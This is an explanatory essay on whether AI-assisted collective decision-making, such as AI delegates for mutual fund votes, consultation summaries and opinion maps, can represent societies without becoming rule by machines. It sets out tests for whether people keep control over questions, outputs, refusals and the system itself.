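# Can AI-assisted collective decision-making represent whole societies without becoming rule by machines?

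## What the question is and why societies differ from organisations

AI-assisted collective decision-making is the use of artificial intelligence in any procedure that turns the views of many members into one group decision. The group may be a country, a town, a company or the savers in an investment fund. AI systems can sort the comments of thousands of people and draft statements that people on opposing sides accept, and researchers have proposed letting these systems vote on behalf of people who are absent. Whole societies might be represented better with such tools, but the tools might also lead to rule by machines, in which automated outputs settle public decisions and nobody can in practice judge, refuse or change them. The question is whether a society can gain better representation from AI and still govern itself.

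In the early 2000s, the American rule for allocating donated kidneys took account of time on the waiting list and of the extra years of life a recipient could expect. Critics asked whether it was unfair to the elderly, whether it recognised medical urgency, and whether it treated demographic groups alike. Patients, experts and advocates argued through many rounds of public consultation, which led to a new algorithm that weighs ten variables. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that doctors and patient groups praised it widely, but they see a serious limitation in the 20 years the process took. Although an algorithm now ranks the patients, people argued about what it should weigh, and no AI system took part in the consultation.

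Those 20 years involved three different activities: representation, deliberation and aggregation. Representation means acting or speaking for people in a way they have authorised and can correct. A patients' association represents people on the waiting list if those people gave it that role and can take it back. Deliberation means weighing reasons together before deciding, with the chance that participants change their minds. Aggregation means combining individual views or votes into one result by a stated rule, as an election count does. Deliberation and aggregation can each happen without the other, as in a good seminar that takes no vote or an opinion poll whose respondents never discuss the questions.

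A large language model is an AI system that can read, summarise and write text. It is first trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further for particular tasks. Older consultation software could group people by how they voted on short statements, but it could do little with the reasons they wrote down. People who study democracy have taken an interest in language models because these models can process those reasons.

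### Why scale sets equality, participation and deliberation against each other

The political scientist James Fishkin named the underlying difficulty the trilemma. As Tessler and colleagues describe it, democracies want political equality (every voice or vote counts the same), participation (as many people as possible use theirs) and deliberation (citizens consider the issue carefully). Familiar institutions achieve two of these at the expense of the third. A national vote provides equality and participation but little deliberation. An open online forum can have participation and deliberation, but organised interests and people with easier access are overrepresented. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected residents learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations, protects equality and deliberation, but nearly everybody is left out.

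The conflict hardly arises in a small group. Twelve people who speak for five minutes each need an hour, while a million residents would need about nine and a half years. The number of relationships grows even faster, from 66 pairs among twelve people to 11,175 among 150. Motives also change with size. *Democracy When the People Are Thinking* (Fishkin, 2019) criticises modern reforms for bringing power to the people while giving them little reason to think about how to use it. One vote among millions seldom has enough influence to justify a weekend of study, and the people who study anyway are unlikely to resemble those who don't.

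Ancient Athens faced the same problem. The place where its Assembly met held about 6,000 people, but there were 30,000 to 60,000 male citizens, so most of those entitled to vote could not attend a given meeting. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not vote at all. The Athenians supplemented the Assembly with bodies chosen by lot, including a council of 500 that decided which proposals the Assembly could consider. Fishkin points out that random selection still works in larger populations, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on the size of the sample and very little on the size of the population. A sample can be used to infer what the whole population would conclude if it could consider the matter under good conditions, but the population as a whole has not actually done so.

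The trilemma is therefore a practical conflict, not a logical necessity. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have designed a "Deliberation Day" meant to engage the entire population, which would satisfy all three aims if anyone could organise it. Tessler and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ask whether language models could do some of the organising, since a model can take in far more text than a person chairing a discussion. The experiments they draw on used groups of up to five people, so they do not show that this would work for a whole society.

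### The proposal for mutual funds

Organisations face the same trilemma on a smaller scale, and there is an unusually complete proposal for one of them, the mutual fund. A mutual fund pools many savers' money to buy shares in companies. The shares carry votes on who sits on the board, on executive pay, and on shareholders' proposals about matters such as emissions or lobbying. The fund's manager casts these votes. Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026), in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, calculate that three managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together cast about 29 per cent of the votes at the median large American company.

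Managers cannot decide how to vote from the balance sheet alone, so their votes also depend on someone's values, which the savers did not choose. On a hundred environmental and social resolutions between 2021 and 2023, the three firms voted the same way only 31 per cent of the time. BlackRock supported 73 per cent of the resolutions on civil rights and racial equity, while Vanguard opposed all of them.

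The managers' own remedy is pass-through voting. Each saver picks a ready-made voting policy from a short menu, and that policy determines how their portion of the fund votes. When Vanguard offered individual investors this choice in its pilot, 2 per cent made one, and 40 per cent of those handed the decision back to Vanguard, so only about 12 in every thousand moved their vote elsewhere. Hart and colleagues attribute this to rational apathy, meaning that a saver with 500 companies in the portfolio and almost no chance of swinging any vote is better off ignoring the voting altogether.

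The number of participants has since grown, from over 82,000 in the 2025 voting season (Vanguard, 2025) to more than half a million a year later (Vanguard, 2026). But eligibility also expanded, to about 22 million people in early 2026 (Vanguard, 2026), which puts participation at a little over 2 per cent. This figure is rough, because the two counts come from different months and may not cover the same people, but it gives no sign that apathy has declined. Vanguard's *Investor Choice* (2025) reported that participation was on track to pass 10 per cent, but it counted only clients who hold the funds directly through the firm.

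Hart and colleagues would replace the menu with an investor assembly modelled on citizens' assemblies. A lottery would select 150 of a fund's investors, who would meet for two weekends a year, choose their own topics, question experts and write guidelines for the fund's votes. At first the fund could overrule them if it gave a detailed justification. With 150 seats, a group that makes up 2 per cent of the pool has a 95.2 per cent chance of having at least one member in the assembly. Two weekends in person would cost about $1.1 million, compared with the $480 million a year that Vanguard earns from its funds tracking the largest American companies. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection is the weak point, because people can decline the invitation.

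In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), Fulay, Demir and colleagues propose the alternative that uses AI. The political theorist Hélène Landemore co-wrote both proposals, which seem to be two attempts at the same problem. Fulay and colleagues object that an assembly seats at most a few hundred people out of millions, so it leaves out many savers' particular views. They would give each investor an AI delegate, a system that speaks or votes for one identified person who is absent. The investor answers questions about their background and policy views, some of them open-ended, and updates the answers over time. A language model uses the answers to estimate how that investor would vote on each proposal. The investor is then told of the vote and the reasoning behind it, and can correct the delegate for future votes.

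Fulay and colleagues judge any system of shareholder representation by five desiderata:

1. Individual preference representation: how far one investor's own priorities show in the final vote. A menu of bundled policies does poorly here.
2. Voting preference fidelity: how accurately the mechanism captures and carries out what investors prefer, without distortion from biased questions or a faulty algorithm.
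3. Preference quality: whether the preferences are those of somebody who has learned about the proposal and thought it through.
4. Scalability and cost efficiency: what the system costs in money and in investors' time once it covers millions of people.
5. Shareholder engagement and education: whether it draws investors into corporate governance or lets them forget about it.

These conflict with one another, much as Fishkin's aims do. The sharpest conflict is between fidelity and quality. An investor who has spent four minutes on a questionnaire might hold different views after a month of study, and the delegate can vote on only one set. Fulay and colleagues suggest that models could in time predict the better-informed vote. That could improve decisions, but it weakens the investor's authorisation of the vote, since nobody can check the prediction against anything the investor has actually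 thought. They call for research into ways of presenting such predictions to the investor for validation, which seems a minimum requirement.

The paper's larger claim is that shareholder voting offers a test bed for AI representation in general, with lessons for legislation and public participation. It is a proposal and research agenda with no experiment of its own, and its claim that delegates could capture preferences rests on earlier studies of language models. It calls such delegates "incorruptible" but later warns of algorithmic manipulation and capture, and the warning deserves more weight. The paper also acknowledges that its method adds up the views of people who never meet or deliberate, and that it remains an open question whether models could simulate what investors would conclude together. For now, Fulay and colleagues regard AI delegates as a prelude or complement to assemblies.

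### A fund with seven investors

The arithmetic of the proposal is short. If investor i has put the amount sᵢ into the fund, that investor's voting weight is

vᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ

that is, the investor's money divided by everybody's money. For a proposal pₖ, the model takes what it has on the investor's preferences, xᵢ, and returns a probability between 0 and 1 that the investor would vote yes, written πᵢ(xᵢ, pₖ). The fund's estimated support for the proposal is the weighted sum

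Σᵢ vᵢ πᵢ(xᵢ, pₖ)

The fund can then split its shares in that proportion or cast them all with the majority.

In a hypothetical fund of $100,000, Investor A holds 40 per cent of the money and six others hold 10 per cent each. A proposal would require a company to get shareholders' approval for its lobbying campaigns.

| Investor | Money | Weight | Predicted chance of a yes | Contribution to the sum |
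|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| B, C, D and E, each | $10,000 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| F and G, each | $10,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Whole fund | $100,000 | 1.00 | | 0.42 |

Four of the seven investors probably favour the proposal, but the fund's estimated support is 0.42, so it votes no if it follows the majority of its money. Even if the model predicted every investor's view perfectly, with four certain supporters and three certain opponents, support would be 0.40 and the fund would still vote no. The six smaller investors can outvote A only if all six agree, since five of them only produce a tie. The system can therefore represent shares perfectly and still treat people very unequally. For a fund that is the intended result, because shareholder votes follow money. In Fishkin's terms, though, weighting votes by money gives up equality from the start.

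A technical setting can matter as much as the weights. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether the fund should round each prediction to yes or no before adding them up. If A's predicted chance of a yes rises from 0.10 to 0.45, rounding still counts A as a no, so support is 0.40 and the proposal fails. Without rounding, support is 0.56 and the proposal passes. The choice of rounding rule therefore decides the outcome in this example, since the investors act the same way in both cases.

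In the investor assembly, each share counts as a lottery ticket, so larger investors are more likely to get a seat, but every member has one equal vote and nobody can hold two seats. A pension fund with 10 per cent of the money would almost certainly get a seat, but it would have only one of the 150 votes. Richer investors still get more seats as a group. If a million savers hold $20,000 each and another million hold $10,000 each, the richer million get 100 seats and the poorer million get 50. Most residents would rightly see a public assembly chosen this way as rigged.

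### What changes when the group is a society

Weighting by money is the easiest difference to remove. Setting every vᵢ to 1/n, where n is the number of people, gives each person equal weight. In the seven-investor fund, the original predictions then average about 0.56, and the proposal passes. The other differences concern what membership means, and changing the weights can't remove them.

Investors choose to join a fund and can often sell if they are dissatisfied. Most people are born into their society, and escaping one of its laws may mean giving up a home, a job and a language. The difference is one of degree. Hart and colleagues note that Americans who save through an employer's retirement plan have little or no way out of its index fund, because the few alternatives tend to cost more and spread risk less well. They conclude that people who can't leave will start demanding a voice. That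 argument applies much more strongly to a country, which is why both AI-assisted representation and its failures would matter more there.

The investor-assembly plan would also let savers leave without selling, since at first they could withdraw their votes even after the assembly had decided. Its example is a devout Catholic who discovers that the guidelines now favour access to abortion. Ireland put abortion to a citizens' assembly and then to a referendum, but voters on the losing side could not withdraw from the resulting law.

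The law also enforces public decisions through courts, fines and police. Most of the shareholder proposals at issue are advisory, and a company can ignore them, although a large fund can retaliate by voting against its directors. A bad prediction by an AI delegate in a fund shifts a small fraction of an advisory vote. If a comparable error helped to decide who gets housing or a kidney, people would bear a loss that they could not sell or refuse.

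Investors also largely share at least one aim, a return on their money. Milton Friedman argued on this ground that companies should pursue profit and let shareholders give to whatever causes they like. Hart and colleagues reply that this separation fails wherever preventing a harm costs less than repairing it, as with pollution, so even investors must settle questions of value together. A society lacks even this shared aim. The people who argued over how to allocate kidneys wanted fairness to the old, help for the most urgent cases and the most years of life gained, and these aims have no common unit of measurement. Averaging predicted preferences can produce a number in such a dispute, but only after someone has made a political decision about what to average.

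Finally, a society limits what its majority may do. Fishkin describes constitutional guarantees as protection against tyranny of the majority. A fund also has limits, since its manager has a duty to act in investors' best interest. But citizens need protection from one another's votes on a much wider range of matters, including speech, worship and personal liberty, and the weighted sum has no term for these protections.

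Decisions made inside organisations can also affect the wider society. When State Street began a campaign against companies with few women on their boards, and the other two large managers joined it, 495 American companies added at least one female director, an effect similar to that of a government rule. Hart and colleagues therefore distinguish internal legitimacy, the justification of a fund's power to its investors, from external legitimacy, its justification to the public. An AI delegate for every investor would improve internal legitimacy, but it could do little for people who own no shares, and investors are on the whole richer and older than voters. In a discussion reported in the Wheeler Institute's *Democratising Corporate Governance*, the proponents of investor assemblies accepted that they aim to improve shareholder democracy and do not solve the problem of making companies accountable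 to society.

### Which lessons carry over

The mathematics of sampling is the same for a society as for an organisation, and so is the importance of who writes the list of options. Under pass-through voting the manager offers the list of policies, and Hart and colleagues observe that the power to set an agenda often matters more than the power to choose from it. This would also apply to a city that let residents, or their delegates, vote among options that a department or a model had drafted.

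Accuracy tests carry over in part from funds to societies. Fulay and colleagues propose to collect investors' real votes on existing proposals and compare them with the predictions. Researchers could do the same with citizens who volunteer their views on a policy, though volunteers may differ from everyone else. The secret ballot prevents this comparison in elections, because no record links a named voter to a vote. Pilots in funds could also show whether people read their delegate's explanations, correct its mistakes, or stop paying attention after a few months, which would be useful to know in any setting.

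The 2 per cent figure is a poor guide to whole societies. Hart and colleagues argue that apathy should be worse among shareholders than among voters, because most voters feel some duty to inform themselves and turn out. Fulay and colleagues' best answer to the fear that delegates will disempower people is that savers who hardly ever vote can only gain influence from a machine that votes for them. That answer depends on low turnout, since people who already vote could lose influence.

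An organisation's way of getting consent does not work for a whole society. A fund can make delegation the default, tell its customers, and let those who object opt out or, where they can, move their money. But silence is poor evidence of consent from residents who are bound by the law and cannot leave. A delegate system that passed every test of fidelity in a fund could, in a parliament, accurately represent a majority's wish to take away a minority's rights. Protection against that has to come from outside the count, from people and courts with the power to refuse the result.

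## Where informing people ends and governing them begins

The power to refuse a result comes late in a decision, after someone has chosen the question, collected the opinions and cut a long list of possibilities down to a short one. An AI system can do any of that work without formal power over the outcome, so a final vote or signature doesn't prove that people governed. One way to find where help turns into control is to divide a decision into separate jobs and ask who does each.

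### Five roles in one decision

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer such a division. They write about companies and governments that make decisions about AI, and they want to describe how much power such a body has really handed to the public. They call the body a unilateral authority, meaning that within some area it can decide without anybody else's approval. A democratic process, such as an election or a citizens' assembly, can take over five roles from it:

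1. Informing decisions: the process produces recommendations, and the authority interprets them as it wishes.
2. Specifying options: the process produces a decision complete enough to carry out. The authority carries it out by default, unless it amends or vetoes it through a procedure fixed in advance.
3. Making decisions: the result binds the authority, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed remit.
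4. Initiating processes: a binding process starts automatically when a stated condition occurs, so the authority can't avoid one by never asking.
5. Setting the rules of the process, or metagovernance: the democratic system itself decides when and how such processes run.

These roles define levels from 0, where the authority keeps all five, to 5, where it has given them all up within some area. Ovadya and colleagues took the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. One of their examples is Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, which had a roughly representative group of Americans propose and rate principles for an AI system. The company removed duplicates, altered the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. Ovadya and colleagues see this as arguably a move to level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed in advance how it would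 edit, accept or reject what the group produced.

A single institution can also operate at two levels. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts (level 4), but its opinions on general policy are only advisory (level 1). The investor assembly proposed for mutual funds would start at roughly level 2, since the fund could overrule it by giving a detailed justification.

Ovadya and colleagues ask whether a democratic process or a unilateral authority fills each role. This report adapts their framework to examine whether people or an AI system fills it. The two questions can have different answers, since a dictator can fill all five roles with human officials, and residents can vote to hand one role to software. Their levels also build on one another, whereas an AI system can take over a single role without the others. The table applies the adapted question to a town deciding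 what to do about traffic in its main shopping street.

| Role | People fill it | An AI system fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Staff read the residents' comments and report on them | A model sorts the comments and writes the report |
| Specifying options | Councillors and residents draft the plans for the ballot | A model drafts the plans and picks the shortlist |
| Making the decision | Residents vote | Software adopts the plan with the highest predicted support |
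| Initiating | Residents petition for a vote | Software calls a vote when complaints pass a threshold |
| Setting the rules | The council decides what the software may do | Software adjusts its own threshold and chooses its own data |

AI can affect a role that people still fill. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) makes this argument about votes that citizens initiate. Generative AI can draft the law, help mobilise supporters and tailor the persuasion to each voter. This makes such votes cheaper and more frequent, and could let more people put a question to the country. The article also raises the concern that the same efficiency erodes deliberation, weakens civil society and fills campaigns with synthetic content that damages trust.

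There are good reasons to think that formal status is a poor guide to whether AI is informing people or governing them. Relying on it alone would give a clear line, with AI informing people in the table's top row and governing them from the third row down.

### When people cannot follow the procedure

John Danaher gave the best-known of these reasons in *The Threat of Algocracy*. He uses "algocracy" for any system of governance in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so structure what the people inside the system can do. This is broader than rule by machines in the sense used so far, because a system with human supervisors still counts. He uses the word neutrally because he thinks such systems have real benefits, and he isn't worried about computers that seize power and pursue their own interests.

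Danaher separates two worries that people often confuse. Hiddenness is the worry that somebody collects our data without our consent, and opacity is the worry that we can't understand the basis for a system's results. Privacy law addresses hiddenness, but Danaher thinks opacity has had too little attention. Opacity concerns legitimacy, the property that gives a public procedure the right to coerce people.

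Danaher's argument builds on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If good outcomes are what justify a political procedure, and some people are better than others at recognising good outcomes, it seems to follow that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because a procedure must also be justifiable to the people under it by reasons they can grasp. Danaher replaces the wise few with algorithms. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both, which threatens legitimacy even if outcomes improve.

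His example is an Amazon warehouse. Workers used to put books with books and could find their own way around. Under what the company calls chaotic storage, software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products sit side by side. Everybody understands that this is meant to save space and time, but nobody can keep track of the shelves or plot a route through them without the software. Workers could hardly do their jobs if they ignored it, even though they have not lost any formal right to do so.

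Danaher argues that people must be able to examine and criticise the factors an algorithm uses, as well as know its purpose. Taxpayers, for example, would need to know which factors trigger an audit, not only that an algorithm looks for probable tax evaders. If the state respects people as moral equals, he argues, it can't coerce them merely by promising that the system works. He doesn't require them to understand every line of code. But he thinks even this middle level of understanding is hard to reach, because companies and agencies keep their algorithms secret, machine learning produces rules that no programmer wrote, and each new program is built on many older ones.

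The claim that algorithms reduce participation and comprehension is the weaker part of the argument. Danaher infers it from how the technology works and from examples like the warehouse, but he doesn't measure how much people understood before. A taxpayer in a purely human system may know just as little about why an inspector picked her file. Danaher also accepts that algorithms can do good, such as by finding patterns of evasion that an understaffed tax office would miss, so he looks for ways to keep them while preserving a human role.

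The obvious safeguard is human review, which European data law has long required for some automated decisions. Danaher doubts that this is enough. A reviewer cannot assess a system that nobody can interpret, and if only specialists can interpret it, courts and citizens must take their word, so experts end up ruling instead of the algorithm. The Ash Center's *How AI Fails Us* raises a related concern that autonomous AI in general tends to concentrate decisions in an engineering elite. It proposes moving research money towards tools that help people cooperate.

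Danaher also considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant to explain the other systems. He compares this to chess, where teams of a human and a computer were playing the best games when he wrote. Strong players were often poor partners for the computer because they overruled it too readily. If a personal assistant also works best when its user defers to it, it may do little to reduce people's deference to machines. Still, Danaher allows that several partial remedies might be enough in combination, so he is less pessimistic than he first appears.

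### Formal decisions and public debate

Opacity is a worse problem with language models, because their usual output is prose. In *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) would keep the models well clear of formal decision-making, the procedures that end in a law, a ruling or an elected government. But they think the models could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, find others who share their concerns and hold leaders to account.

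The case against formal use begins with summaries. A summary has to leave things out, and the shorter it is, the more the model has to decide what counts. Suppose a council receives 10,000 comments on a plan. A 200-page digest can keep nearly every distinct argument, but to fill a single page the model has to rank them. If the council asks for one sentence stating what residents want, the model in effect chooses among their positions, so summarising has become a decision procedure without anyone adopting it as one.

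A majority vote is also a decision procedure, but anyone who can count can check the result by recounting the ballots. A model's summary can't be checked this way, because a second run may produce a different summary and there is no correct total to compare them with. Lazar and Manuali consider this especially serious where people disagree deeply and have unequal power, since the losers then need a fair and transparent procedure to accept the result. They add that some parts of democracy have value apart from their results, so automating those parts would lose something even if every outcome stayed the same.

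The argument about checking is strong, but the boundary between formal and informal is less secure. A summary of a public debate on a news site belongs to the informal sphere, but if ministers read it every morning, it may influence more laws than an official consultation. The American kidney rule, by contrast, is an algorithm at the centre of a formal decision, and its ten variables came out of years of public argument. Lazar and Manuali's objection applies to language models, whose workings people can't retrace, and not to every formal use of a computer.

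Involving more people in more decisions may not solve these problems. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes broader and deeper public participation in governing AI. He argues that it rests on weak grounds, duplicates existing institutions and uses up resources in ways that create new injustices. He would rather make the administration that carries out decisions more democratic. He is writing about governing AI rather than using AI to govern, but his doubts about participation apply to both. A consultation can have a million participants and still give them no power over the result, so the number of participants doesn't show whether people govern.

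### Reading the public's wishes from data

Some writers would welcome a much larger role for machines. In *General Will 2.0* (published in Japanese in 2011), the Japanese critic Hiroki Azuma starts from Rousseau's strange remark that the general will would emerge if well-informed citizens did not communicate with one another before deciding. Azuma thinks the idea makes sense now that people leave records of what they search for, write and watch. Together these records might reveal wishes that nobody would state in a debate. He would still have politicians and experts deliberate rather than let a database rule, but they would constantly see the public's reactions, much like the viewers' comments that scroll across the picture on a Japanese video site.

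The economist Yusuke Narita goes much further in his 2022 book on democracy in the 22nd century. He proposes collecting data continuously from the internet, cameras and sensors, with elections as just one source among many. Algorithms would infer from the data what people value and then choose policies that serve those values. People would mainly step in to reject bad choices. Narita suggests that politicians would be left with the role of mascot, which cats could take over.

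In terms of the five roles, Azuma's data inform decisions and put pressure on decision-makers. Narita's algorithms also specify the options and make the decisions, but people keep a veto.

Both proposals respond to a real weakness of elections. Voters get one choice every few years to cover hundreds of issues, and most have no time to study any of them. César Hidalgo's augmented democracy, in which each citizen has a personal software delegate, starts from a similar complaint. In *Algorithmic Augmentation of Democracy*, Burgess (2022) offers some philosophical support for such ideas. He uses four hypothetical cases to argue that a more extreme technological change need not be worse for democracy or the rule of law, and that resistance to it may partly come from a general aversion to algorithms.

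People often do things they don't endorse, so data on their behaviour can misrepresent their values. Someone who scrolls through angry posts until two in the morning may want a law against feeds designed to keep her there, yet a system that infers values from clicks could record her as satisfied. Her vote could correct this only if it counted for more than her scrolling, and someone has to decide how much each counts. Saetra et al. (2022), in *Avoid Diluting Democracy by Algorithms*, accept that AI may excel at aggregating preferences but deny that politics resembles chess or economic optimisation. They urge developers to look for ways AI can promote understanding and deliberation among people.

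Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey by IE University in which 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31 per cent among the British, 40 per cent among Americans and above 75 per cent among Chinese respondents. These people were reacting to an idea rather than a working system, and their answers fall far short of authorising one. But a majority could one day vote for something like Narita's plan. Whether they still governed afterwards would depend on how well their veto worked and whether they could vote the plan out again.

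### Three cases

An opinion map shows which groups of participants agree and disagree with which statements. The number of groups the software creates can change whether the map shows common ground, even though the map seems only to inform people. Suppose 1,000 residents of the town vote on the statement "Delivery vans should use the shopping street only before 10 a.m." The software divides them into a group of 400, of whom 80 per cent agree, and a group of 600, of whom 70 per cent agree, so the map shows common ground. If the software creates three groups instead, the 600 might split into 400 people with 90 per cent agreement and 200 with only 30 per cent. The same 420 of the 600 still agree (360 plus 60), but the map now shows a group that opposes the rule.

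If the council publishes the votes and treats the map as one piece of evidence, the choice between two groups and three does little harm, because anyone who dislikes the map can draw another from the same votes. But if the council has promised to discuss only statements that every group supports, the number of groups determines what gets onto the agenda. The software and its formal role are the same in both cases. The map governs only in the second, because of a rule that people made about its use.

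Next, suppose an AI system chooses the options for a vote. There are three plans for the street: close it to cars, close it only at weekends, or leave it open. A hundred residents rank them as follows.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Close | Weekends | Open |
| 35 | Open | Weekends | Close |
| 25 | Weekends | Open | Close |

The weekend plan would beat closing the street by 60 votes to 40 and would beat leaving it open by 65 to 35. Suppose a model drafts the ballot and drops the weekend plan to offer a clear choice. The street stays open, by 60 votes to 40. Every resident has voted freely and the count is correct, but 65 of the 100 would have preferred the weekend plan, which they never saw. Although the model had no vote, it influenced the outcome more than any resident did. An official who drafted the ballot would have had the same power,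 but residents could have demanded her reasons and voted out the council that employed her.

The third case is an advisory system. A housing office uses software to recommend which applicant should get each vacant flat, and an official decides. Officials adopt 98 of every 100 recommendations. That rate alone doesn't show whether the software is really in charge. The officials may have refused the only two wrong recommendations, in which case they did their job perfectly. But if ten were wrong, they approved at least eight of them.

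The office could find out which it is by slipping recommendations with known errors into the queue and counting how many the officials catch. It could also look at their working conditions. An official with 120 recommendations in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each. If acceptance takes one click while refusal takes a written report and a talk with the manager, the 98 per cent may reflect the effort of refusing more than the quality of the advice. Even good advice can weaken the people who receive it. After five years of approving recommendations, the office may have nobody left who could allocate the flats without them. The University of Kaiserslautern's *New paper on digitization and democracy in Politische Vierteljahresschrift* describes an argument that relying on machines only because they perform satisfactorily prepares the ground for paternalism and dependence.

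Judging by formal status gives the wrong answer in all three cases, or at least leaves them open. It can also mislead in the other direction. A machine that counts paper ballots produces a binding figure, but it hardly governs anyone, because officials keep the ballots and can recount them by hand.

### Four tests

The cases turn on a few practical conditions, which apply to any of the five roles.

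1. Who sets the question? People should choose the problem and be able to add, reword or remove options before the choice. One sign of failure is that no option has ever reached a ballot unless the system proposed it.
2. Can people check the output? Somebody independent of the operator should be able to take the inputs and find out whether the output follows from them, or at least compare it with what the participants said.
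3. Can people refuse the output at a bearable cost? The cost includes time, money, risk to a career and the loss of any service that depends on acceptance.
4. Can people change or end the system? This takes a body with the power to do it, and some other way of getting the work done in the meantime.

The shortlist for the street fails the first test. Danaher's demand for comprehension and Lazar and Manuali's point about recounts are both reasons for the second. The third has to include practical difficulties, because the warehouse workers' freedom to ignore the software means little if they can't find anything without it.

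The fourth corresponds to metagovernance. In *Let Siri or Alexa vote for us?*, Innerarity concedes that people can't fully control a process while it runs automatically, and argues that they should therefore design the framework and values within which it runs. That seems right, but designing the framework once is not enough. If residents vote overwhelmingly for an automated system and then discover that only its owner can alter it, they can't withdraw their consent.

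Both the people who operate a system and the people who live with its results need some way to say no to its decisions, though not necessarily the same one. The housing official may be free to overrule the software while the applicant has no way to appeal. Or the applicant may have a right of appeal to an official who never overrules the software.

The answers will usually be matters of degree. The public argument over the kidney rule gave people a good deal of control over what the algorithm weighs, and they changed the old rule. But the change took many years, too long for some of the patients whom the old rule treated badly. How much control is enough depends on the stakes. A slow complaints procedure is acceptable at a library that lets software choose which new novels to display, but not at a housing office.

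### Voting rules and bureaucracies are impersonal too

A sceptic could say that none of this is unique to machines. Voting rules turn ballots into results without regard to anyone's reasons, and officials apply regulations that they didn't write and may not agree with. Danaher takes his vocabulary from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who describes three ways of structuring what people do. Markets use prices, bureaucracies use laws and algocracies use algorithms, though the three overlap in practice. If an election can follow an impersonal procedure and still be self-government, the sceptic could ask why adding software should turn such a procedure into rule by machines.

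Some philosophers think impersonal procedures are an advantage. Sparks and Jayaram (2021) observe that governments already use automated systems to avoid discretion, for instance when a red-light camera issues a ticket without a traffic officer. This may reduce how much some people dominate others, because an officer can let a friend off and stop a stranger whose looks he dislikes. Danaher reports a similar argument from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, but adds that bias can also enter when programmers translate a task into code.

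These arguments show that impersonality is not the problem, and a system doesn't fail any of the four tests for being impersonal. The red-light camera does rather well on them. A legislature set the rule, the driver can look at the photograph, which is easier to check than an officer's word, a court can cancel the ticket, and the town can take the camera down.

Elections also pass, though less easily than people assume, because the voting rule can change the result. If the town puts all three plans on the ballot and the one with the most first choices wins, the street closes with 40 votes, although 60 of the 100 residents rank closure last. So the same residents could get any of the three results, depending on the list and the rule. The election still passes because residents can work this out with a pencil, complain about it and campaign for another rule. Some countries allocate seats by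 formulas that few voters could reproduce, but any newspaper can recalculate the seats from the published totals.

Bureaucracies are the harder comparison, because many people have received decisions from government offices that they could neither understand nor afford to challenge. Danaher concedes that deference to experts is already part of public life, but replies that we should not cherish a compromise we happen to live with. Some human offices fail the tests, and deserve to. Replacing such an office with an algorithm that people can check could even give them more control. But an office's failings don't justify a system that nobody can check either, especially one that can repeat the same mistake in every case it handles.

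### Describing a public also changes it

Another objection is that informing people can't be separated from governing them, because describing public opinion always shapes it. Once a poll divides a country into supporters and opponents of a policy, people with mixed views begin to place themselves on one side, and politicians address the two camps. If this is right, mapping public opinion always involves some governing, even when the aim is only to inform.

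Research on AI and democracy gives the objection some support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the literature on AI and the aggregation of opinion for relying on strong but often unstated assumptions about how democracy works, which lead scholars to some problems and away from others. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy built into a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements of agreement for groups. Such systems have to simplify what people say, and how they do it reflects somebody's view of what a good discussion should achieve. The public will appear more united through a tool that rewards agreement than it might through one that looks for the sharpest disputes.

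The objection is correct about influence, so the first test must cover descriptions as well as ballots. Whoever writes the statements for an opinion map, or decides how many groups it shows, sets part of the question. However, not all influence is government. A journalist who describes a town as divided affects its politics, but the residents can still read another paper, write a letter of complaint or prove her wrong at the next meeting. They lose that freedom when there is only one description, when the council must act on it, and when nobody else has the data to produce another.

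The town can therefore take a fairly cheap precaution by publishing the votes behind its opinion map, with names removed, and commissioning a second map from a group that disagrees with the first. If the two maps look alike, residents have some reason to trust them. Where they differ, the council has to explain in public which one it relied on and why. Small towns may lack the money or skills to do this, in which case the supplier's map is likely to be the only one they see.

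## Who takes part and whom they represent

Two opinion maps of a town can be similar and both be wrong about the town, because they describe only the residents who voted. Organizers choose whom to invite, and invitees choose whether to respond. Before an AI system reads any comments, these choices have already limited whose opinions it can find.

A large number of participants does not by itself make a result representative, though organisers often treat it as proof. Statisticians call a group representative if it resembles the population in whatever respect matters, such as the share who want a shopping street closed. Representing people can also mean acting for them with their authority. An elected councillor may do this even if she is older and richer than nearly all her voters. A well-drawn sample may closely match a town's population without any resident having asked its members to speak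 for them. Most public consultations elect nobody, so they can claim at most that their participants resemble the population.

### Why 18,000 people can be worth 129

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng gave a formula for how far a sample misses the truth in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018):

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average opinion among participants minus the average in the whole population. The share of the population that takes part is f. The standard deviation, σ, measures the spread of opinion, and for a yes-or-no question it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the population splits evenly. The correlation between taking part and holding the opinion is ρ, which is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to take part and positive if supporters are more likely to take part. Random selection keeps ρ very close to zero, but it can be further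 from zero when people choose for themselves whether to take part.

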